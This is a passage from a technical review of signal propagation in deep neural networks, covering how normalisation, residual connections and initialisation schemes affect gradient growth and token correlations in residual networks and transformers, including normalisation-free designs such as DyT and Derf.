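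Small groups behave more like batch normalisation, because the mean and variance of a few neurons fluctuate strongly. In a linear network without biases, these fluctuations multiply the average squared gradient by (G − 2)/(G − 3) per layer for groups of G neurons, the same factor as for a batch of G examples. The factor is 1.20 for groups of 8 and 1.03 for groups of 32.

Lubana, Dick and Tanaka (2021), in *Beyond BatchNorm*, compared ten normalisation methods in image classifiers. At initialisation, gradients grew most towards the input with instance normalisation, followed by batch, group and layer normalisation. Activations for different images were most similar with layer normalisation. Networks with more similar activations before training learned more slowly, and this similarity largely predicted which method would train fastest in a given architecture.

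They also extended the argument that batch normalisation prevents rank collapse. They argued that with group normalisation, the rank of the last hidden layer's activations is at least of order √(N/G). The proof is only a sketch, but in random 30-layer convolutional networks with 64 channels, the measured rank was proportional to √(N/G) for group sizes from 1 to 64.

The group size must therefore balance keeping inputs distinct against keeping gradients stable. In 20-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100, fairly large groups gave the best test accuracy. Lubana and colleagues point out that the optimum lies where their curves for gradient growth and similarity cross. But the two quantities have different units, so the crossing point depends on the scales chosen for the axes.

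### Leaving out the centring

RMSNorm leaves out the centring. In a wide network, this makes no difference to χ when the values have mean zero, as they do before the activation function and after erf or tanh. After ReLU, the outputs have a positive mean, which RMSNorm keeps, so E[φ²] replaces Var[φ] in the formula. This gives χ = σw²/(σw² + σb²), which never exceeds 1.

| Normalisation in a wide ReLU network | χ | Largest χ |
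|---|---|---|
| None | σw²/2 | no limit |
| Layer normalisation or RMSNorm, before ReLU | σw²/(σw² + 2σb²) | 1 |
| RMSNorm, after ReLU | σw²/(σw² + σb²) | 1 |
| Layer normalisation, after ReLU | 1.467σw²/(σw² + σb²) | 1.467 |
| Batch normalisation, before ReLU, large batch | 1.467 | 1.467 |

In ReLU networks, then, centring causes the chaos and rescaling only holds the signal size fixed.

At finite width, the mean of a layer's pre-activations is not exactly zero. At initialisation, its square is about 1/N of their mean square in a layer of N neurons, or 0.2 per cent when N is 500, but training can increase it. Adding the same vector to the incoming weights of every neuron shifts all of an example's pre-activations, and therefore their mean, by the same amount. Zhang and Sennrich point out that layer normalisation removes this shift but RMSNorm does not.

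The shift cannot arise if the weights leaving each neuron of the previous layer sum to zero and the biases also sum to zero. The pre-activations then have mean zero for every input, so layer normalisation and RMSNorm perform the same computation. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) builds on this kind of constraint to identify which layer normalisations RMSNorm can replace without changing the network's predictions or the course of training.

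## Normalisation combined with residual connections

Residual connections keep gradients from vanishing, but gradients can still explode, growing exponentially with depth. Normalising the signal inside the residual branch, the layers that the connection bypasses, slows this growth to a power of the depth.

### A residual connection without normalisation

Suppose each layer computes z_new = z + Wφ(z) + b. The new weights and biases have mean zero and are independent of z, so the mean squares of the two parts add up:

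q_new = q + σw² E[φ(z)²] + σb²

χ = 1 + σw² E[φ′(z)²]

The residual connection contributes the 1 in χ. As Doshi and colleagues note, χ is therefore never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the weights are zero. This removes the ordered phase. The signal size also has no steady value, and its growth depends on the activation function.

With ReLU, the residual branch adds an amount proportional to the signal size q, so both q and the squared gradient grow by a factor of 1 + σw²/2 per layer. He initialisation, which keeps both constant in a plain network, doubles them at every layer of a residual one. Over 100 layers, they grow by a factor of about 10³⁰.

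With tanh or erf, the branch output saturates, so each layer adds at most σw² + σb² and the signal size grows only in proportion to the depth l. Meanwhile more and more neurons move into the flat parts of the activation function. The fraction still in the steep part near zero is proportional to 1/√q, and so is E[φ′²]. For erf this gives

χ_l ≈ 1 + c̃/√l,  with c̃ = 2σw² / (π√(σw² + σb²))

The terms c̃/√l add up to about 2c̃√L over L layers, so squared gradients grow roughly as exp(2c̃√L). This growth is slower than exponential in L but faster than any power of L. Doshi and colleagues call such a network subcritical.

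### Which quantities predicted performance

*Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) first derived these growth laws, for fully connected networks without normalisation. Its "reduced" network adds the activation function's output directly to the layer's input, while its "full" network multiplies that output by a second weight matrix before adding it.

In both kinds of tanh network, the correlation between two inputs converges to a steady value below 1. Its distance from that value shrinks as a power of depth, with an exponent between 0.36 and 0.5. This is much slower than the exponential convergence of plain tanh networks away from the edge of chaos. At ordinary depths the network is still far from its steady state, which is why Yang and Schoenholz describe it as hovering over the edge of chaos.

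In the full ReLU network, the weight gradients are the same size in every layer, even though the gradient with respect to the signal explodes. Each weight gradient is the product of a backward gradient, which grows towards the input, and a forward signal, which shrinks towards the input by the same factor. Bias gradients don't include the forward signal, so they explode.

Yang and Schoenholz then trained residual networks of many depths and weight variances on MNIST. For tanh, gradient explosion predicted which initialisations worked. The largest weight variance that still gave the best test accuracy followed the curve σw²L = 170 in reduced networks and σw²L = 145 in full ones. The predicted gradient growth is constant along each curve. To leading order, their formulas give growth in the squared gradient of about a million-fold for the reduced network and 35,000-fold for the full one. This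 is comparable to the growth of e¹², or about 160,000-fold, at the limit of 12ξ∇ in plain networks.

A tanh residual network with four times as many layers needs about a quarter of the weight variance at initialisation. The initialisation rules of Glorot and Bengio and of He do not depend on depth, so they cannot be optimal for these networks.

ReLU networks were most accurate just short of the depth at which signals overflowed the computer's number format, where gradient explosion was also nearly at its worst. Yang and Schoenholz concluded that what matters for ReLU is how far apart the network moves two inputs. Experiments with ordinary ReLU cannot test this, because distances, signal sizes and gradients all grow at nearly the same rate, so they repeated the experiment with powers of ReLU, z^α with α below 1. Accuracy followed the contours of equal distance rather than those of equal gradient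 growth.

In those networks the squared distance grows in proportion to the signal size, so a larger output alone could also explain the better performance. The cosine similarity between inputs, which removes the effect of size, did not predict performance in any of the experiments.

### Normalising inside the branch

Now let the branch normalise its input first, so that the layer computes z_new = z + Wφ(ẑ) + b, with ẑ = z/√q in a wide layer. With ζ a standard Gaussian variable, define

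A = σw² E[φ′(ζ)²],  B = σw² E[φ(ζ)²] + σb²

Each layer adds exactly B to the signal size, so q_l = q₀ + Bl. The branch's contribution to χ is A divided by this growing signal size:

χ_l = 1 + A/(q₀ + Bl) ≈ 1 + (A/B)/l

The terms 1/l add up to about ln L, so the squared gradient grows in proportion to L^(A/B) over L layers. The exponent A/B is the value of χ for the same layer-normalised network without residual connections, where the squared gradient scales as (A/B)^L instead.

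For ReLU without biases, A equals B. With σw² = 2 and q₀ = 1, the factors are 2/1, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, so their product after 100 layers is exactly 101.

A saturating function such as tanh or erf also limits the size of the inputs to the weights, but it is a poor substitute for normalisation. Normalisation divides every neuron by √q, which reduces all squared slopes by a factor of q. With tanh or erf, the few neurons near zero keep their full slope, so the average squared slope falls only as 1/√q. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) finds the same two growth laws in transformers.

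The table gives the growth of squared gradients in four erf networks, all with (σw², σb²) = (1.5, 0). The residual networks start at a signal size of 0.5, and the other two are at their steady signal sizes.

| Network | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.7 | 18,000 | 10⁴² |
| Layer normalisation only | 7.7 | 700 million | 10⁸⁸ |
| Residual connections only | 74 | 5 million | 10²¹ |
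| Both | 24 | 370 | 6,200 |

At this weight variance, residual connections alone make the explosion worse up to about 250 layers. With layer normalisation in the branch, they start to help at a shallower depth, but this combination is still worse than the plain network at 10 layers because most of its growth occurs in the first few layers.

Combining normalisation with residual connections also slows the merging of inputs. As the signal grows, each branch changes the correlation by a shrinking fraction of the change a plain layer would make. In the ReLU example above, two unrelated inputs reach a correlation of about 0.64 after 100 layers, whereas a plain ReLU network on the edge of chaos raises their correlation above 0.996.

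Batch normalisation in the branch works similarly, with E[φ′²]/Var[φ] replacing A/B for large batches. This ratio is 1.467 for ReLU. Over 100 layers without residual connections, squared gradients grow by a factor of 1.467¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁶. With residual connections and one layer per branch, they grow by a factor of the order of 100^1.467, or about 900. Batch-normalised residual networks can therefore have hundreds of layers.

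### Criticality at any initialisation

Doshi and colleagues derived a formula that covers connections of any strength μ, where the layer computes μz + Wφ(ẑ) + b. For μ below 1, the signal size settles at B/(1 − μ²). Dividing A by this value and adding μ² for the connection gives

χ = (1 − μ²) A/B + μ²

This is a weighted average of A/B and 1. A stronger connection therefore brings χ closer to 1 without moving the boundary between order and chaos. For erf at (1.5, 0), the depth scale ξ is 4.9 layers without the connection and 24 layers at μ = 0.9. At μ = 1, the formula gives χ = 1 for every weight variance, bias variance and activation function. Doshi and colleagues describe such a network as critical at any initialisation.

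"Critical" here means that gradients change as a power of depth, whose exponent still depends on the activation function and on the ratio of the two variances. The weight variance σw² cancels from every χ_l if there are no biases and the first layer uses the same weight variance as the others, because q₀, A and B are then all proportional to σw².

They tested the prediction by training fully connected networks of 50 layers on Fashion-MNIST over a grid of weight and bias variances. With layer normalisation and μ = 1, the networks trained at every point on the grid. Erf networks with residual connections but no normalisation also trained over a wider range than plain ones, as expected from subcritical growth.

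Doshi and colleagues then replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation in ResNet110, a 110-layer convolutional residual network. At μ = 1, the measured χ was close to 1 for all settings. With weight variance 2 and no biases, training accuracy rose steadily with μ. Their theory for fully connected networks predicts that a ReLU network without biases is critical at every μ, but ResNet110 was in the ordered phase when μ was well below 1. They attribute this difference to correlations between positions in the image, which the theory leaves out.

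The last test used MLP-Mixer, an image classifier whose fully connected layers alternate between mixing across image patches and mixing across channels. With 100 blocks and μ = 0.5, it trained well on CIFAR-10 only when initialised near the critical line. With μ = 1, as in the original design, it trained well from a variety of initialisations.

### Residual blocks close to the identity

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, reached a similar explanation by analysing the forward signal. With He initialisation, a batch-normalised branch adds a variance of about 1 regardless of its input. The signal entering block l therefore has a variance of about l, and the branch contributes a fraction 1/(l + 1) of the block's output variance. Most blocks in a deep network therefore start out close to the identity function.

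Across the network as a whole, however, an input with variance 1 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the signal's variance after 100 blocks, and the residual branches supply the rest.

Without normalisation, the branch output has the same variance as the block's input, so the variance doubles at every block. This doubling probably explains part of the conflict between the gradient measurements of Bjorck and colleagues and the theory of Yang and colleagues.

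If small branches are the main benefit of normalisation, making the branches small directly should be able to replace it. De and Smith did this with SkipInit, which multiplies the output of each branch by a single learned number α. They trained Wide-ResNets, residual networks with extra channels, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, where d is the number of residual blocks and a dash means that no learning rate worked.

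| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| SkipInit, α = 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| SkipInit, α = 1/√d | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| SkipInit, α = 1 | 93.0 | – | – |
| Each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4 | 88.9 | – |

Scaling each residual branch by α = 1/√d limits growth across d blocks. If the unscaled branch preserves the size of signals and gradients, each block multiplies their squared size by 1 + α². Over all d blocks, the product is (1 + 1/d)ᵈ, which never exceeds e. With α = 0, every block starts as the identity.

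The networks divided by √2 fail even though their signals don't explode, so De and Smith conclude that stable forward propagation is not enough for training. In a fully connected ReLU version of this network, χ is also 1, so gradients keep their average size too. A likely explanation for the failure is that each block still changes a correlation half as much as a plain ReLU layer would, so 1,000 layers merge all inputs. With α = 1/√d, each block makes only about 1/d of a plain ReLU layer's change, so the whole network changes a correlation by roughly as much as one ReLU layer.

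The position of the normalisation layer matters for the same reason. Batch-normalised networks could not be trained at large depths when they did not shrink the residual branch relative to the skip path, for example because they also normalised the skip path.

### Fixup and the size of the first update

A year earlier, Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, had removed normalisation with a different argument. They began by proving that exploding outputs force gradients to explode. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input x of a block by some factor scales the class scores by the same factor. For the usual classification loss ℓ, this leads to

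‖∂ℓ/∂x‖ ≥ (ℓ − H) / ‖x‖

where H is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. H cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, so a very large loss at initialisation implies a large gradient in the early blocks.

Their remedy controls how far one gradient step moves the network's output. They showed that updates to different branches push the output in similar directions, so with L branches each should contribute only about 1/L of the total change. To see what this requires, take a branch that multiplies a number x by m weights, a₁a₂⋯a_m x. The derivative with respect to one weight is the product of x and the other m − 1 weights. A gradient step changes the output by the learning rate times the square of this derivative. If all weights equal a and x is 1, the square is a^(2m−2), and setting it to 1/L gives

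a = L^(−1/(2m−2))

Fixup multiplies the standard initial weights in each residual branch by a factor that is 1/√L for branches of two layers, where L is the number of residual branches. It also initialises the last layer of each branch to zero and adds a few scalar biases and multipliers.

On CIFAR-10, Fixup matched batch normalisation in networks of up to 10,000 layers at the same learning rate of 0.1. But this test measured accuracy after a single pass through the data, so it shows only that training started well. Dividing each block by √2 failed beyond 100 layers at this learning rate.

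Zhang, Dauphin and Ma regard the rescaling by L^(−1/(2m−2)) as the essential step. De and Smith found that either this rescaling or initialising the last layer of each branch to zero was enough on its own in their networks. Both steps make the branch outputs small at initialisation, so the precise exponent seems to matter less than Fixup's derivation implies.

### What normalisation still provided

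Scaling the branches solves the problem of depth, but in De and Smith's experiments batch normalisation also allowed larger learning rates, and the noise in its batch statistics acted as a regulariser, reducing overfitting.

The larger learning rates helped only with large batches. In 16-layer Wide-ResNets trained with small batches, the best learning rate was similar with batch normalisation, with SkipInit and with neither, and was well below the largest stable rate. Yet the batch-normalised networks reached higher test accuracy. De and Smith therefore reject the claim by Santurkar et al. and Bjorck et al. that larger learning rates are the main benefit of batch normalisation, at least for residual networks.

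They saw the same pattern on ImageNet with ResNet-50, trained for 90 passes. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 | Batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 75.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Fixup | 74.8 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| SkipInit with biases | 74.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| Fixup with dropout | 75.8 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| SkipInit with biases and dropout | 75.6 | 75.5 | 72.7 |

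At the standard batch size of 256, the unnormalised networks perform as well as the normalised one, and slightly better with dropout. The comparison with dropout slightly favours them because it includes no batch-normalised network with dropout. At a batch size of 4,096, SkipInit falls four points behind, and dropout closes only about half of that gap.

Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, judged that such schemes still generalised less well than carefully tuned normalised networks. They therefore imitated batch normalisation more closely. Their blocks compute

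x_new = x + α f(x/β)

where β is the standard deviation that x should have at that depth. They calculated β in advance, using the rule that each block adds α² to the variance. This gives the same linear growth as batch normalisation without measuring anything during training.

With ReLU and ordinary Gaussian weights, this wasn't enough. They found that in an untrained 600-layer network, the mean of each channel over the batch grew until its square exceeded the channel's variance. Different images then produced nearly the same activations. This happens because ReLU's outputs have a positive mean, which batch normalisation subtracts in every branch.

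Their remedy, Scaled Weight Standardization, subtracts the mean from each neuron's incoming weights and rescales them throughout training. For ReLU, the rescaling corresponds to a weight variance of 2/(1 − 1/π) ≈ 2.93. Half of this is 1.467, the value of χ that Fei and colleagues obtained with a similar correction. A plain network with these weights would be chaotic, but in a residual network, dividing by β makes each branch contribute less as depth increases, so the growth is again only a power of depth.

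With this change, the signal statistics were almost identical to those of a network that applies batch normalisation after the ReLU. On ImageNet, the networks matched or exceeded the accuracy of their batch-normalised counterparts at depths of up to 288 layers, where they reached 79.5 per cent. They still use normalisation, but apply it to the weights at every step instead of to the signals.

Networks without normalisation still trained poorly with large batches until *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) added adaptive gradient clipping. This limits each gradient in proportion to the size of the weights it updates, which replaces some of the automatic control over step sizes that batch normalisation provides. It also made stronger data augmentation possible. The best network reached 86.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet without extra data and 89.2 per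 cent after pre-training on 300 million images. Removing batch normalisation also shortened a training step of the smallest network from 112 milliseconds to 73.

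## Transformers: attention, the placement of normalisation and its removal

A transformer is a residual network whose input is a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, with one vector for each token. The theory therefore has to track correlations between tokens of the same input as well as between different inputs. Attention, one of the transformer's two kinds of layer, averages over the tokens and so makes their vectors more similar at initialisation.

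### Attention as an average over tokens

Let x_s be the vector of token s in a sequence of n tokens. For each pair of tokens, an attention layer computes a score (Qx_s)·(Kx_t)/√d_k, where Q and K are weight matrices (the query and key matrices) and d_k is the length of the vectors they produce. The softmax function exponentiates the scores of token s and divides them by their sum, which gives positive weights A_st that add up to 1. The output for token s is

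V Σₜ A_st x_t

where V is a third weight matrix, the value matrix. After attention, a small fully connected network, the MLP, processes each token separately. An attention layer and an MLP, each with its own residual connection, form one block.

Theorists often approximate every attention weight at initialisation by 1/n. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) prove in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that, for their initialisation, this approximation becomes exact as d_k tends to infinity, and they find it good at d_k ≈ 512. With uniform weights, every token receives the same vector, the mean of all tokens after multiplication by V.

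### Rank collapse

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that in networks made only of attention layers, all tokens converge to one vector at a doubly exponential rate if the weights are small enough. Their proof does not assume uniform attention. If the tokens differ from a common vector by amounts of size r, the attention weights of two tokens differ only by an amount of order r², because adding the same amount to all of a token's scores does not change the softmax. These weights then multiply differences of size r, which leaves differences of order r³. Leaving out constants, a difference of 0.1 becomes 10⁻³ after one layer and 10⁻⁹ after two. In their experiments, the collapse also occurred with weights too large for the theorem.

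An MLP can slow the collapse by stretching differences between tokens. Layer normalisation cannot prevent the collapse in a network without residual connections. The proof uses a normalisation that rescales features rather than tokens, which is closer to batch normalisation. The conclusion still holds for RMSNorm, which leaves the angles between tokens unchanged.

Residual connections help more, since they give the signal a path that skips every attention layer. Dong and colleagues proved only that some choices of weights then preserve the differences between tokens, but Noci and colleagues showed that random weights still align the tokens as depth increases. For long sequences and linear MLPs, their formulas for the mean squares and inner products imply that each block multiplies c/(1 − c) by 1 + a², where c is the correlation between two tokens and a is the factor that multiplies the attention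 branch.

With a = 1, two tokens that start at a correlation of 0.2 reach 0.999 after 12 blocks. With a = 1/√L in a network of L blocks, the total factor never exceeds e, and the same tokens end at about 0.4 however deep the network is. The same scaling keeps signals and gradients stable in residual networks without attention. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) also found in *Transformers Get Stable* that dropout prevents complete collapse, as it does for pairs of inputs in fully connected networks. Their initialisation and scaling scheme, DeepScaleLM, let them train transformers with 1,000 layers.

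Collapse harms training because once all tokens are equal, every weighted average of them is the same, so changing the attention weights has no effect. Noci and colleagues proved that, under uniform attention, the gradients of the query and key matrices are then zero. The value matrix still receives a gradient. In their experiments on German-to-English translation, it was harder to train deeper networks out of a state in which tokens were strongly aligned.

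They also found that the gradient norm grows linearly with token size for the value matrix and cubically for the query and key matrices. This could explain why transformers usually need optimisers such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) traces rank collapse to a gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix. This gap also causes the rank to collapse as the sequence gets longer, even within one layer. The weights in each row of the attention matrix add up to 1, so a vector of ones is always an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The paper proposes removing this direction from every attention matrix.

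Large query and key weights avoid uniform attention but can make each token attend to only a few others, which makes training unstable. Giorlandino and Goldt (2026), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, call this entropy collapse and give an algorithm for computing which initialisations avoid both failures.

### One exponent for tokens and one for gradients

In a fully connected network, χ governs both how nearby inputs behave and how gradients behave. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, found that a transformer needs a separate number for each. They assumed that all tokens start with the same length and the same pairwise correlation, and tracked these two quantities through blocks with tanh MLPs. To keep the signal's size steady, they multiplied each residual branch by α and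 its shortcut by √(1 − α²), whereas a standard transformer does not scale the shortcut.

The angle exponent λₐ is the logarithm of the factor by which one block multiplies 1 − c when two tokens are nearly aligned, where c is their correlation. If λₐ is negative, the effect of attention dominates and the tokens collapse onto one line. If it is positive, the MLP dominates and pushes nearby tokens apart until all pairs have the same correlation below 1. With α² = 1/8 in both branches, λₐ changes sign when the standard deviation σw of the MLP weights is about 2. At λₐ = 0, the tokens still merge, but 1 − c falls only as 1/L with depth L.

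The gradient exponent λ_g is the logarithm of the factor per block for squared gradients. In a deep network, their formulas for the two exponents simplify to

e^λₐ = M (1 − α²),  e^λ_g = M (1 − α² + α²/q*)

where M is the factor for the MLP and its shortcut, and q* is the steady signal size. Near collapse, a difference between two tokens passes through the attention shortcut only, because the average removes it from the branch. A gradient shared by all tokens can also travel back through the branch, which adds the term α²/q*. Forward collapse can therefore coexist with exploding gradients, and transformers have four possible regimes instead of two.

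Simulations of 16-layer transformers with 256 tokens matched the predicted lengths and angles. The theory does not cover causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in language generation. Both exponents were larger when measured with causal attention, but they depended on the initialisation in much the same way.

To test whether the exponents predict training, Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers for 15 passes through Food-101, a dataset of photographs in 101 food categories. They varied α from near 0 to 0.95 and σw from 0.2 to 4. The lowest test losses occurred only where both exponents were close to zero. A formula based on the larger of |λₐ| and |λ_g|, with fitted weights, closely predicted the final loss up to 4.6, the loss expected from guessing.

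The experiment varied only two initial settings, so almost any two independent functions of them would contain the same information. The result therefore does not establish that two numbers summarise all the initial settings, but it is informative that such a simple formula fits. The equations above show that both exponents can be exactly zero only when α is zero in the attention branch. In practice, the criterion favours small residual branches, and deeper networks need smaller ones.

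### Normalisation before or after the sum

Standard transformers use layer normalisation or RMSNorm in one of two places:

- Post-LN: x_new = LN(x + f(x))
- Pre-LN: x_new = x + f(LN(x))

Here f is an attention layer or an MLP. Post-LN is the original design. Pre-LN is the residual network with normalised branches from the previous section, plus one more normalisation layer before the output.

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, used mean-field theory to explain why post-LN transformers need warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate from a small value at the start of training. At initialisation, post-LN gives parameters near the output large gradients, so a full-sized learning rate makes training unstable. In pre-LN, the signal size grows with depth, and the final normalisation divides squared gradients by that size before they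 reach the last block. Pre-LN transformers can therefore train without warm-up.

Further from the output, post-LN gradients can instead vanish exponentially, a result Alekseev credits to Kedia and colleagues. For uniform attention, a simple estimate is that if the attention branch adds as much variance as the shortcut carries, the next normalisation halves the squared gradient. The attention branch averages over tokens, so it passes back almost none of the gradient specific to one token and does little to offset this loss.

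Pre-LN avoids this. Its branches shrink relative to the signal, which also slows rank collapse, so 1 − c falls as a power of depth instead of exponentially. Dong and colleagues' finding that normalisation does not help applies only to networks without shortcuts.

Post-LN remains attractive if one can make it converge. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a method that stabilises post-LN training and gives better results than pre-LN.

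### Deep layers that contribute little

With pre-LN, later blocks change the signal less. If every branch adds the same variance as the initial signal, the thirty-second branch supplies only 3 per cent of the total variance at that point. Researchers call the resulting waste of later blocks the curse of depth. Most large language models use pre-LN, and *GPAS* (2025) lists the LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek series among them.

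During training the growth can become much faster. *Peri-LN* (2025) found that, at intermediate points in training, signal sizes were nearly constant in post-LN but grew exponentially in pre-LN. This growth can produce "massive activations", individual values so large that they may exceed the range of the computer's number format.

Exponential growth of the signal does not by itself explain why deep layers contribute little. Each branch receives a normalised input, so the signal can grow exponentially only if later branches produce exponentially larger outputs, and those branches would keep a constant share of the signal. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) assumes both exponential growth and independent Gaussian weights, but such weights would give linear growth if their variance were the same in every layer. Direct measurements of what layers do are better evidence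 than the paper's calculation.

The same paper trained pre-LN models of 12 to 32 layers that differed only in depth, and found that layers in the deeper models were less useful and more interchangeable. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The number of effective layers rose with model size, but their share of all layers stayed about the same. Larger Qwen models are also wider, which may explain why this share did not fall as it did when only depth changed. Models trained for long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than their base models, and models did not use more layers on harder problems.

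*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration of work in some layers of protein language models, including models that do not generate output one token at a time. The pattern is therefore not limited to human language or next-token prediction.

Several remedies control the size of the signal. *GPAS* scales down the activations between blocks without scaling down their gradients, and reports faster convergence with pre-LN and four other designs. Peri-LN normalises both the input and the output of each branch. *μnit Scaling* (2025) normalises only the output, so that each branch adds a controlled amount regardless of the attention weights. It tests this design against pre-LN in 100-layer models.

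A smaller signal does not guarantee that deep layers do more. LayerNorm Scaling, for example, divides the output of the l-th normalisation layer by √l. At initialisation this slows the growth of the signal, but it shrinks the later branches even more. In the example above, the thirty-second branch's share falls from 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the method did not discernibly improve the use of depth. Models of 1.7 billion parameters that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their later layers more. This suggests that the order in which layers learn matters as well as the size of the signal.

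Averages over depth can also hide changes in individual layers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured how strongly each layer stretches small disturbances in two small Pythia language models at different stages of training. The average settled early, but the values for individual layers kept changing. The result is preliminary because the study used only eight prompts, but it is a reason not to judge a trained transformer by one number fixed at initialisation.

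### Replacing normalisation with a fixed curve

Normalisation also takes time, because the network has to compute a mean or a variance for every token. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each normalisation layer, including the last, with Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

The function acts on each neuron separately and computes no statistics. Training adjusts the number α along with the usual scale γ and shift β. The rest of the network, including its activation functions, stays the same.

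The idea for DyT came from plotting layer normalisation's outputs against its inputs in trained transformers. The plots form an S-shaped curve like tanh, especially in deeper layers. The formula for RMSNorm explains this shape. If one neuron's input x varies while the others stay fixed, its output is √N x/√(x² + R), where N is the width and R is the sum of the squares of the other inputs. This is nearly linear for small x and levels off for large x. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm using an approximation, and also obtains a related function, DyISRU, that treats outliers more like normalisation does.

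According to *SCALAR* (2025), transformers with DyT match or exceed their normalised counterparts, which suggests that the main benefit of normalisation may be to compress large values. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, then searched a large set of functions for a better one and chose Dynamic erf (Derf):

Derf(x) = erf(αx + s)

with learned α and s, which start at 0.5 and 0. It outperformed layer normalisation, RMSNorm and DyT in image recognition and generation, speech and DNA modelling. They attribute most of the gain to better generalisation, not to a better fit to the training data.

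DyT and Derf resemble normalisation only while R stays the same. When the whole signal grows, the curve of RMSNorm widens with it, but the curve of DyT or Derf keeps its width until training changes α. The signal grows from block to block in a deep residual network, so this difference affects gradients.

### Alekseev's recurrences

Alekseev calculates the effect for transformers with ReLU MLPs, uniform attention without a causal mask, and tokens of equal length and equal pairwise correlation. Let q be the signal size of a token and p the covariance between two tokens, so that c = p/q. The normalisation layer, or the function that replaces it, turns q and p into q̃ and p̃ before they enter a branch. For long sequences, the updates are

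- attention: q_new = q + v p̃,  p_new = p + v p̃
- MLP: q_new = q + w q̃,  p_new = p + w q̃ f(p̃/q̃)

where f is the ReLU correlation map for He initialisation, and v and w are set by the weight variances of the two branches. Attention adds the same amount to q and p because every token receives the same average.

The partial Jacobian norm, which measures the growth of squared gradients, stays the same across an attention layer. An MLP layer multiplies it by 1 + w q̂, where q̂ is the mean squared slope of the normalisation layer or its replacement. The two designs differ in these three quantities:

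| | q̃ | p̃ | q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1 | p/q | 1/q |
| Derf with s = 0 | (2/π) arcsin(2α²q/(1 + 2α²q)) | (2/π) arcsin(2α²p/(1 + 2α²q)) | 4α²/(π√(1 + 4α²q)) |

In both pre-LN transformers and those with DyT or Derf, q eventually grows in proportion to depth, and squared gradients follow the same two growth laws as in residual networks without attention. Between block b and the last of B blocks, squared gradients in pre-LN transformers grow as (B/b)^ζ, with ζ = w/(w + v). Transformers with DyT or Derf are subcritical, and their squared gradients grow roughly as exp((√B − √b)/√λ), where λ depends on α and the weights.

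Attention reduces the growth by enlarging the signal without adding to the gradient. The exponent ζ is at most 1 and does not change when all weights are scaled equally. In a Derf transformer, doubling the standard deviation of all MLP and attention weights quadruples 1/√λ.

In pre-LN transformers, the correlation between tokens slowly approaches 1, whereas with DyT or Derf it settles below 1 because a saturating function makes large signals less alike. Removing normalisation therefore keeps tokens more distinct but makes gradients grow faster, the same trade-off as in a chaotic network.

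How much this matters depends on α and the depth. The next table shows how much squared gradients grow from the last block back to the input. The values come from iterating the recurrences with the standard initial weights of a common vision transformer, for which ζ = 2/3, starting with signal size and token correlation both at 0.5.

| | 12 blocks | 36 blocks | 128 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 4 | 9 | 21 |
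| Derf, α = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 27 |
| Derf, α = 1 | 3 | 15 | about 300 |

At Derf's usual starting value of 0.5, gradients grow less than in pre-LN at ordinary depths, and their growth is still similar in the two at 128 blocks. The final normalisation layer adds to the difference, multiplying squared gradients at 128 blocks by about 0.03 in pre-LN and by 0.08 and 0.13 in the two Derf networks.

Alekseev compared the theory's predictions with measured gradients in vision transformers of 128 blocks, using 120 images from CIFAR-100. In the middle and last thirds of the network, predictions were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measurements. Agreement was worse in the early blocks because the theory assumes that patches have equal lengths and correlations. The patches of a real image do not, though the differences fade with depth. The hardest case was large attention weights, where a gradient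 at one token also affects gradients at others. An extended version of the recurrences includes this effect.

### Stability in training

The theory predicts that Derf transformers are more sensitive than pre-LN transformers to depth and to the size of the initial weights, especially at large α. Alekseev tested this by training vision transformers on CIFAR-100, mostly for 10 to 20 passes through the data. Runs of this length are too short to compare final accuracy but long enough to detect failed or very slow training.

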